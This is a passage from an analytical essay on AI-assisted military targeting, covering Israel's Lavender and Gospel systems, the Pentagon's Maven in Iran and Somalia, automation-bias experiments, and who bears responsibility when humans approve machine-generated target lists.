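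The count of strikes must include those that harmed no civilians, and it must be large. Even 2,000 flights without a civilian casualty would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of harmful flights is below about one in 670. A few dozen successful demonstrations would provide almost no evidence about rare mistakes.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies hold much of the evidence, since pilots see video of their attacks and other drones often film the results. The records are weakest for the most autonomous weapons, which may send back no video. Outside monitors can count victims and may identify a drone from its wreckage, but the wreckage may not show whether a person or software was steering just before impact. Monitors are also unlikely to learn of every strike that harmed nobody.

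Heller's estimates from Afghanistan and Iraq concern mistaken identification in earlier wars, and the success rates that CSIS collected in Ukraine measure how often drones hit their targets, not whom they hit. Neither set of figures directly compares human and machine targeting errors. Bo objects that the comparison lacks statistics on human errors. Heller calls this a legitimate concern but maintains that psychological experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy are still useful. Under Heller's rule, an army that wants to let a machine choose its targets must supply the missing evidence.

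A low rate of harm per strike would not guarantee less harm overall. Heller concedes that wars which kill fewer soldiers and fewer foreign civilians may be easier for democracies to start, and calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. But Heller adds that the objection also applies to most other advances in weaponry, and that a ban would bind countries defending themselves, such as Ukraine. More frequent use can also offset the lower harm per strike within a single war. Simpson and Müller's first condition concerns the total risk that civilians face from an army's operations, so a weapon that halves the number of wrongful deaths per strike will fail it if the army responds by striking three times as often.

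## Who decides and who is responsible when a human approves a machine's list

Heller would keep a person in the loop only where armies cannot trust the machine. According to +972's sources, Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, and the Israeli army did keep a person in the loop, but that person may have decided little. This affects who should answer for the death of someone like the shopkeeper with his brother's phone. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who is controlling whom?* that philosophers and lawyers normally hold people responsible only for what they control.

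### What an approver needs

A signature shows only that somebody had a chance to say no. The decision is really the approver's own if a good reason to say no would probably have changed the outcome. For that, the approver needs:

1. **Knowledge.** The approver can see why the software recommended the target, can compare this with evidence from elsewhere, and knows what will happen after approval.
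2. **Time.** The approver has long enough to read the evidence, and is alert enough to notice a mistake in it.
3. **Freedom.** The approver can refuse or ask for more evidence without risking punishment or missing a quota, and a refusal stops the attack.

Having one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, extra time doesn't help an officer who can see only a name and a score. Each is also a matter of degree, so an officer with five minutes and half the file has some, but not much, control.

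An informed approver has some idea of how the machine fails, which can be hard to learn. Christen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether the craft would land safely. Participants were right 68 per cent of the time when a human expert was flying and 58 per cent when an AI was, but did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. An approver might likewise miss a machine's mistake while feeling as sure as when checking a colleague's work.

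### The officer, the analyst and the pilot

| | Reported 20-second check in Gaza | Verification the Israeli military describes | Ukrainian pilot who locks a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A marked name, and whether the target is a man | The sources behind the suggestion, and others if relevant | Live video of the vehicle and its surroundings |
| Time | About 20 seconds | Not stated | The flight, up to the lock |
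| Freedom to refuse | Some, but superiors kept demanding targets | The rules require it; nobody has published how often analysts refuse | Can fly on or pick something else, within orders |
| Power to stop the attack later | Often for hours, but with no new reason to use it | Through the commander | None once the link drops |

The twenty seconds reportedly spent checking a target in Gaza can be enough to recognize an ambulance, but not to find out whether a man belongs to an armed group. More time would not help if the officer looked only at the man's sex. Some names may have received even less attention, since an Israeli intelligence official reportedly said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

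The process that the IDF describes comes much closer to meeting the conditions. A trained analyst examines the basis of each suggestion from the Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer approves the result, and neither of them orders the strike. But the analyst has to consult further sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could follow that rule and still check the shopkeeper's call history without consulting any other source. The wording on Lavender is vaguer. A person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for treating him as a target, but the IDF does not say in its statement what else an analyst must find. It also gives no minimum time for a check.

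The Ukrainian pilot chooses a target from the picture, with no recommendation to accept or reject. Mex, the pilot who hit a distant tank, had to pick it out before the software could follow it. A pilot who chooses wrongly can't correct the mistake once the link drops. In Gaza, hours could pass between the approval and the bomb, so the army had time to call off the strike, but nobody was looking for a reason to call it off.

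The pilot may therefore control more than the approver, even though the drone is a far more autonomous weapon than an unguided bomb. The drone's software takes over the steering after a person has chosen the target. Lavender, according to +972, took over much of the choosing, and a human crew then dropped the bomb.

Pilots could lose this advantage. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on fighter pilots who supervise drones, warns that a pilot might overlook a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft on a list that arrives during combat. As recognition software spreads in Ukraine, FPV pilots could also drift from searching the video to accepting whatever the software points out. Someone who launches a drone that picks its own target controls only the limits of its search.

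### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Even an approver with time to decide and freedom to refuse may go along with a bad recommendation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it could be wrong.

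In the laboratory version, with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. In the online version, with 423 people, they changed their answer 67.3 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. A humanlike appearance made little difference, and participants changed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box. They were somewhat less likely to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

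These people had some reason to trust the robot. They were only a little over 50 per cent confident in their first answers, and they thought it was better at the task than they were. Nobody told them how they or the robot were doing, so they could not find out that it was guessing. An officer who has a name and a score but cannot see the evidence behind them is in much the same position.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants got no advice.

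People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most readily. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. Some of those who switched were accepting correct advice, so the figures are not error rates.

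*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that military personnel might do the aircraft task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, the researchers gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

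On the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. These figures understate the danger because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but the description had little effect on the public.

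The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that cadets distrusted good advice as much as the other group did. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI merely repeated the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516.

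Holbrook's results differ greatly from the cadets'. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but one likely reason is that the cadets could check the advice, whereas Holbrook's participants could only compare it with a fading memory. If so, showing approvers the evidence may help more than warning them about automation bias. Making the software more accurate may not help them stay watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

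Advice can also change moral judgments. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Still, a cadet who changes position twice in one sitting would not be a reliable check on a machine's recommendations about acceptable losses.

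Participants were less compliant in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, where they looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets, and relied on it to a reasonable degree. But the software did not help them find more threats when they were alert, and when they were tired, as officers in the first weeks of a war are likely to be, they became more confident in their false alarms.

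### What students and volunteers can show about officers

Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify threats, and they call for studies with trained personnel. The West Point study partly answers that call, but its cadets were students who took a voluntary survey for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment did not test that.

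Such studies can show that people often follow bad advice and which conditions make this more common. They cannot provide an error rate for Israeli intelligence officers. Experienced officers know more than students and face real consequences, but they also contend with anger, exhaustion, pressure from superiors for results, and having to review many names a day.

More fundamentally, these experiments tested whether participants would disagree with the machine when they were free to, whereas Lavender's users reportedly had the army's permission to accept its recommendations. An officer like B., who had decided to trust the statistics, may have no automation bias, and retraining B. would not have changed the policy.

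An army that wants its approvers to think can change when they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate first, or showing the advice only on request. Christen and colleagues propose that the human decide first and the machine then alert them if it detects a mistake. They imagine a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium. Software recommends bringing it down over a nearly empty park, and a hurried supervisor agrees without learning that the few people there are children at a kindergarten party. If the supervisor had been required to choose first, they might have checked who was in the park.

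A target list makes it harder for an analyst to judge independently, because without the list no analyst would have been looking at a particular shopkeeper. But the analyst could still read the shopkeeper's file before seeing the score the machine gave him. An army could also test its approvers by adding invented people with ordinary civilian records to the list and removing them before any attack. If approvers accept the invented names as readily as the others, their approval is only a formality.

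### Who answers for what

Someone who approves a machine's list may have little control and still deserve blame. A doctor who signs a stack of prescriptions without reading them is to blame for doing so, even though the doctor didn't choose the doses. Blame also isn't a fixed amount divided among everyone involved, so a getaway driver's guilt isn't halved because someone else went into the bank.

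According to +972, the approver knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Someone who approves 50 such names should expect about five mistakes, and cannot plead ignorance because nobody knows which five. Low rank, pressure and permission from above reduce the blame, but they reduce it less for the source who added about 1,200 people to the tracking software in a day on his own initiative. If analysts instead verified each name, they would be to blame only for careless work, as in any other intelligence job.

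The commander who orders the strike usually relies on an analyst's check of the target. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes targets passing from the software to an analyst and then to a commander, though according to media sources the analyst only confirms them. A commander need not repeat the analyst's work, but does need some reason to believe it was done. Otherwise, the commander may be trusting an analyst who simply trusted the software, and nobody will have looked at the evidence. The commander also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, whether a person or the software found the target.

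Whoever set the rules that let officers adopt Lavender's names came closest to making a real decision about them. That authority had the result of the sample check, had far longer than 20 seconds to consider it, and could have refused. If +972 is right, the army decided at this point to kill people like the shopkeeper, by accepting that some of the people it killed would be on the list by mistake.

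Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that officers had only seconds, and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted, which would move responsibility further up the hierarchy. They also write that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not the operator's bias. David Omand, the former GCHQ head, told an audience that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules, according to The National. Under either account of Lavender, whoever set the limits on civilian deaths must answer for those limits. The same leadership was responsible for finding out how well the software worked, yet RUSI saw no indication of a process for correcting the model during use.

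Developers can argue, as Sparrow did for programmers, that they warned the buyer. That defence covers an engineer who told commanders how the software failed and whom the training data left out, but not anyone who labelled civil servants as Hamas operatives while knowing that the army would bomb people based on that label. Lavender's developers were reportedly part of the military, so the army could not blame an outside supplier.

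The same questions have a different answer for the Ukrainian pilot. If the drone's tracker jumps from a tank to a civilian lorry, the pilot is to blame for marking a target in the middle of civilian traffic, but not for a fault that nobody had mentioned. The manufacturer is to blame if it hid the fault, and the ministry is to blame if it bought the software without testing for it.

### The responsibility gap and its rivals

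Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate the principle behind the responsibility gap with a driver whose wheel comes off. A driver who looked after the car and could not have foreseen the accident is not to blame. Lavender's mistakes were more foreseeable. By +972's account, the army had estimated how many men it would get wrong, though nobody could predict which ones. A closer comparison would be a driver who sets off after a mechanic has warned that one wheel in ten comes off.

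A rival explanation is that responsibility exists but is spread over many people, which makes a culprit harder to find. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe agency in these systems as distributed between humans and machines. One team chooses loose training labels, another lowers the threshold, and a third does a quick check. Each step might be tolerable if the others were sound, and each team can assume that they are.

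Blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, summarises a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) cites airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does.

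In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) makes nearly the opposite charge, that AI lets everyone involved escape blame. Downey calls the human in the loop "a convenient fallacy" and argues that AI supplies an alibi for killing on a huge scale with little political or legal consequence. People can excuse themselves by blaming the software for what they approved, or defend using the software by pointing to the human approval.

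Israel's public statements rely only on the second excuse. Israel insists that Lavender is just a database and that people make every decision, which a government trying to blame Lavender would hardly say. The first excuse may still have worked privately. B. said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. In *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority*, Weirich (2024) argues that such software shifts responsibility onto the machine, which cannot bear it, though the people who set it up and use it remain responsible.

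Kneer and Christen's experiment suggests that the public might accept that excuse in part. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story in which either a human or an AI pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. On average, people rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although hardly any philosophers think it makes sense to blame a machine. They blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human, but less than they blamed a human pilot for the same crime. The story was about an autonomous aircraft, so people might react differently to an officer who approves a machine's list.

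| | If officers checked only that the target was a man | If analysts verified every name |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Poor fit, because people knew of the errors and accepted them | Poor fit, because any blameless mistakes would be ordinary intelligence failures |
| Responsibility spread over many people | Partly fits, but one policy mattered more than the rest | Best fit, where several people each missed the same bad data |
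| Moral crumple zone | Fits if the army punishes only the approvers | Fits if an analyst takes the blame for errors in the database |
| Software as an excuse | Best fit for how the practice continued | Poor fit, because people did the work they say they did |

The truth is probably between the two columns, since Kingsley and colleagues found that some units checked carefully and others did not. That finding also counts against Downey's claim that the human safeguard is just a fallacy. The military replied that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy. For the careless units, this could be true and also very convenient for the military, because it would make every unchecked name one analyst's breach of the rules, which is how a moral crumple zone would form.

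There is little sign so far that anyone will be prosecuted for trusting Lavender. The Israeli army has punished hardly anyone, and the two dismissals over the air campaign known by December 2024 were for other reasons. If prosecutors do take up such a case, they should also investigate the analyst's superiors. Christen and colleagues note that the law distinguishes a soldier's own failure from a failure of command, and superiors who demanded more targets every day had good reason to ask how their officers were checking them.

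## Whether the number and speed of targets is a wrong of its own

People may object to the number of targets and how fast officers get through them, even if someone is accountable for every name on the list. This objection combines three claims: that speed makes each decision worse, that more strikes do more harm even if every decision is sound, and that an army with a long list of targets comes under pressure to strike them. Each claim could also be true if human analysts did all the work.

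### What speed does to a decision

Checking all 37,000 names on Lavender's list once would take about 206 hours at the reported 20 seconds each. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working 12 hours a day could finish in just over two weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list held 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and half-hour checks that caught every mistake would have taken five hours of work for each person cleared. These figures are illustrations, because nobody has reported that officers reviewed the whole list, but they suggest that Israel could have checked names more slowly if it had wanted to.

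A quick approval is much less worrying if someone has already researched the target carefully. A clerk with 37,000 paper files would also have to hurry, but somebody would have compiled each file, and an approver who spends 20 seconds on a colleague's full day of research can rely on that research. With Lavender, as the sources described it, those 20 seconds could be the only time anyone looked at the man.

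Schwarz and Renic say a user of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, can make up to 80 approvals an hour, or at most one every 45 seconds. The military wants Maven to help a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology report quoted by C4ISRNET. That is one every 3.6 seconds for a commander working alone, or one every 72 seconds for each member of a 20-person team. The two figures may not be comparable, because a tactical decision may be something smaller than approving a strike.

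Defenders of Maven reply that it saves time on routine work rather than on analysis. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the software can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, who said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an analyst with an hour for each target spent 1.8 minutes on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend the whole hour analysing one target, or 1.8 minutes on each of 33 targets.

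In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The army therefore used most of the gain in efficiency to reduce staff. The exercises don't show whether the soldiers had more time for each target than the 2003 team had.

Quick approval is riskier when the software is less accurate than the people it replaces. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models may do much better.

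### A small error rate across a whole population

Software can also examine far more people than any staff of analysts could. Suppose, as an invented example, that a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

*fighters flagged = 0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000*

*others flagged = 0.01 × 970,000 = 9,700*

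*share of the list that is wrong = 9,700 ÷ 36,700 ≈ 26 per cent*

More than a quarter of the people on the list are civilians, even though the software correctly identifies 99 of every 100 civilians. There are so many more civilians than fighters that misidentifying 1 in 100 civilians still adds many names to the list.

Now suppose that analysts with the same error rates as the software look only at 10,000 people whom informants have reported, half of them fighters. They flag 4,500 fighters and 50 others, so only about 1 per cent of their list is wrong. Their list is more accurate than the software's because they started with people whom somebody had a reason to suspect.

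The 10 per cent error rate that +972 reported for Lavender is a share of the people it marked, not of the civilians it scored. If 3,700 of the names were wrong, that was about one in 620 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. That would put thousands of people in danger, even though an engineer might call it a low false-positive rate. The arithmetic would be the same for human analysts, but no army could pay enough of them to investigate everybody.

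### What is known about the war in Iran

The United States used AI in targeting on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines radar, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications on one map. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped Maven draw up target lists and rank the targets by importance.

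CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. The journalist Katrina Manson told the outlet that officers were gradually losing the ability to cross-check. These figures don't separate the targets the software proposed from those it only displayed.

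On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had changed use.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as did Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes that account to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Bloomberg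 also reported that Maven had recommended the site. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so AI's part remains unresolved.

The evidence is clearer that people missed chances to catch the mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note about them went unseen, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

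A human planner with the same map might well have picked the same building. Semafor notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with older images to see the change. That takes time, so Minab supports the case for slower checks more than it supports the claim that software chooses targets badly. Software could also help with the comparison. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

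### More strikes, even if each one is sound

An army could check every target carefully and still kill more civilians by striking more often. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the numbers of targets that militaries announced in recent campaigns. Setting those numbers beside the civilian deaths it cites gives a rough rate for each:

| Campaign | Targets | Average per day | Civilians reported killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
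|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, October 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 | Over 6,000 in the first month | About 55 |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | At least 271 | 17 |
| Yemen, 2025 | Over 1,000 in 52 days | Just under 20 | At least 258 | About 26 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 | Over 200 | About 22 |
| Iran, first days of 2026 war | About 4,000 | About 1,000 | Over 1,100 | About 28 |

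These rates are crude because the periods for Gaza don't match exactly, the 2026 death count comes from an Iranian monitoring group, and one target may take several strikes. But the day in Lebanon had the most targets and the fewest deaths per target. Airwars warns that nobody can work out civilian harm from the number of targets alone, because the rules of engagement, the intelligence and the number of people living nearby also matter.

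In Somalia, American strikes reportedly became both more frequent and deadlier. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven reached American forces there, in December 2017, with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79. If strikes had stayed as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 extra deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

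Maven may have caused neither increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes there. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but says the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to determine AI's role.

### Why proportionality can permit a very large total

Proportionality is little help in judging the number of strikes because soldiers apply it to one attack at a time. Suppose a commander reasonably judges that killing a particular fighter is worth an expected two civilian deaths. If commanders approve 5,000 similar strikes on the same basis, they will kill about 10,000 civilians without anyone breaking the rule.

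Strikes that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total, because military gains and civilian harms often don't grow at the same rate. The harm may have grown 5,000 times without the gain growing as much. Killing the last thousand fighters may matter little if the enemy's force has already collapsed, or if it replaces them as fast as they die. Meanwhile, each destroyed street makes the next one worse to lose, because the survivors have fewer homes and hospitals left to go to. In principle, a commander should allow for this by giving later strikes a lower military value. But an officer who has only the name of one target and a fixed limit on civilian deaths can't see enough of the campaign to do that.

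One proposal is to judge strikes together rather than one at a time. When Britain ratified the First Additional Protocol, it declared that military advantage meant the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If armies may add up the gains, they should add up the civilian deaths too. But judging the whole war at once could make an aim such as destroying Hamas seem to justify almost any single strike.

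Some international lawyers instead apply the proportionality rule of jus ad bellum throughout a war. They hold that a state defending itself must keep asking whether its total use of force is still proportionate to the threat. This test covers cumulative harm directly, but it is for governments to apply and gives an intelligence officer no reason to reject the next proposed target.

A daily cap on expected civilian harm is easier to apply. Israel's high command kept one for two days, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Under a cap, someone has to add up the expected harm, and officers have to choose between strikes as they approach the limit. But 500 a day would still have allowed strikes to endanger 15,000 civilians a month, and officers might treat a cap as an allowance to use up. A better cap would fall over time unless commanders could show what earlier strikes had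 achieved.

### Civilian death ratios in Gaza

People often use the ratio of civilians to fighters killed as a measure of the total. In May 2025, an internal Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. +972 compared that number with the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted to get its figure of 83 per cent civilians, or about five civilians for each fighter. Israeli commanders had publicly claimed about 20,000 dead fighters by early that year. With the same total, their number would mean that about 62 per cent of the dead were civilians, or about 1.7 for each fighter.

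The database probably misses fighters whom Israeli intelligence could not name, so 83 per cent may be too high. The public claim may include men whom soldiers assumed to be fighters because of where they died. The ministry's count does not separate fighters from civilians and has missed people buried under rubble. Israel also distrusts the ministry because Hamas ran it. Whether a policeman counts as a civilian or a fighter depends on who is classifying the dead, which was already a problem in Lavender's training data.

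Even an agreed ratio would not show whether there were too many strikes. A campaign of ten strikes and one of 10,000 can have the same ratio, even if the second kills a thousand times as many people. The ratio also does not measure proportionality, because the value of an attack depends on what it achieves, and killing one commander may achieve more than killing 50 guards.

### Whether a long list creates pressure to strike

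Running out of targets used to slow an air force down. Airwars, citing +972, notes that before October 2023 the Israeli air force could run out of targets of military value at a rate of 100 to 200 attacks a day. The Gospel removed that limit by producing targets "almost automatically", in the words of a +972 report quoted by The Conversation.

That does not prove that the list itself caused the strikes. In Gaza, the reported pressure came mostly from superiors, whose demands for more attacks led officers to lengthen the list. Human analysts with a daily quota would have felt the same pressure and might have accepted weaker evidence to meet the quota. With the software, officers could keep meeting such demands for longer.

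A list may still create some pressure to attack. If an officer spares a listed man who later kills a soldier, superiors will want to know why, which they wouldn't ask if the man had never been listed. Finding a target can also create a decision that nobody would otherwise have faced. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

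Having more targets than it can strike could also make an army more selective. A commander with 1,000 targets and enough aircraft for 100 strikes could pick the 100 that endangered the fewest civilians. Whether this happens depends on what is scarce. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly had fewer guided bombs than identified targets, so it did not use guided bombs on junior targets.

### How to test the case for faster targeting

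American officers value Maven's speed because it lets them keep striking before an enemy can rebuild, according to Klare. That could spare civilians if it ended a war sooner, but an army that triples the daily death toll must end the war in less than a third of the time to reduce total deaths. Israel struck Gaza at an exceptional pace in October 2023, and the war lasted about two years. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, so this war alone can't show whether speed reduces total deaths.

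Investigators could compare a campaign's results with its planning papers if commanders wrote down beforehand how long they expected the campaign to take at different rates of strikes, and what they expected those strikes to achieve. Investigators would also need to know when the enemy lost the ability to launch missiles or move troops, and how many strikes came after that.

Logs of approval times and refusals would help show whether software frees time for checks, especially if they also recorded which evidence each reviewer opened. If reviewers rejected 20 per cent of suggestions on quiet days but 2 per cent on busy ones, and the targets were otherwise alike, that would be strong evidence that rushed reviewers were missing mistakes. If rejections stayed level while reviewers opened more evidence, CSIS's defence of the system would look much stronger. The same records could show whether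 officers accepted less important targets as the list grew, and whether they ever decided not to attack an approved target.

Much of this would have to come from governments that now publish very little. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still classified. Even official acknowledgements can be incomplete. A Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq in February 2024, and the Pentagon later admitted that they had caused one civilian casualty, but it was Airwars that identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

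## Whether Ukraine's just cause changes what its drones may do

The objections to hasty approvals and huge target lists apply to any army, whatever its cause. But someone who would deny autonomous weapons to Russia may still want Ukraine to have them, because Ukraine is resisting an invasion. That position is easiest to defend if the justice of a country's cause (jus ad bellum) can change the rules on how it fights (jus in bello).

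### The traditional answer

Michael Walzer, the American philosopher whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, separates the question of whether a war is just from the question of whether it is fought justly. In *Introduction*, a preface to a set of essays on Ukraine, Braun (2024) quotes Walzer's remark that "war is always judged twice" and finds Russia in the wrong on both questions.

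Walzer's best-known example is Erwin Rommel, a general who fought for Hitler but did not carry out an order to kill captured commandos. In the passage reprinted in The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016), Walzer does not blame Rommel for fighting, because soldiers do not choose their country's wars, but would have blamed him for killing prisoners. On this view, soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill each other and the same duty to spare everyone else. In *It's No Crime to Be a Russian Soldier in Ukraine*, Walzer grants that refusing to fight is commendable but asks whether it is morally obligatory.

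If Russian soldiers keep the same permissions in war despite their unjust cause, Ukraine's just cause gives its soldiers no extra ones. Walzer considered a "sliding scale" that would let a country break more rules the more just its cause. *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust* recounts that he rejected it for a narrower exception called supreme emergency, which overrides the rules only when catastrophe is imminent. Ukraine had its best claim to that exception in early 2022, when Russian tanks were trying to encircle Kyiv. The exception is harder to invoke in a slow war of attrition. Ukraine would not need it to use a drone that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers.

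Enemark (2024), in *Returning the War to Russia*, applies the traditional view to Ukraine's strikes. After drones crashed into office buildings in Moscow in July 2023, President Zelenskyy said the war was returning to Russia's "symbolic centres and military bases", and called this "absolutely fair". Enemark accepts attacks on the bases but not on the symbolic centres, assuming the centres are not military. The civilians there threaten nobody, even though Russia invaded Ukraine and committed war crimes.

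That December, an attack on the Russian city of Belgorod killed at least 20 people. Britain's envoy told the UN Security Council that if Russia wanted someone to blame for Russian deaths, it should start with President Putin. Enemark compares this with the view of General William Sherman, who burned Atlanta in 1864 and blamed the cruelty of war entirely on those who had begun it. Enemark argues that people who rightly resist aggression are still partly responsible for the harm their resistance does. He also doubts that frightening Russian civilians would work. British bombing of German cities hardened Germans' support for the war, and in 2022 Russia imprisoned more than 20,000 people for publicly opposing the invasion.

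Enemark discusses drones in general, including remotely controlled ones and ones preprogrammed for a one-way flight, but does not specifically discuss weapons that select their own targets. The argument applies to them too, because it is about what an army aims at. If Ukraine may not steer a drone into a block of flats, it may not launch one that searches for blocks of flats to attack. An army aims an autonomous weapon by choosing the search area and the list of objects to attack, and those choices must respect distinction. Using a drone that flies to a Russian air base and picks out a bomber is consistent with Enemark's argument.

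The traditional view also rules out a looser standard for Ukraine's mistakes. If one wrong target in 50 is too many for a Russian drone over a Ukrainian town, it is also too many for a Ukrainian drone attacking targets of similar military value in a similar Russian town.

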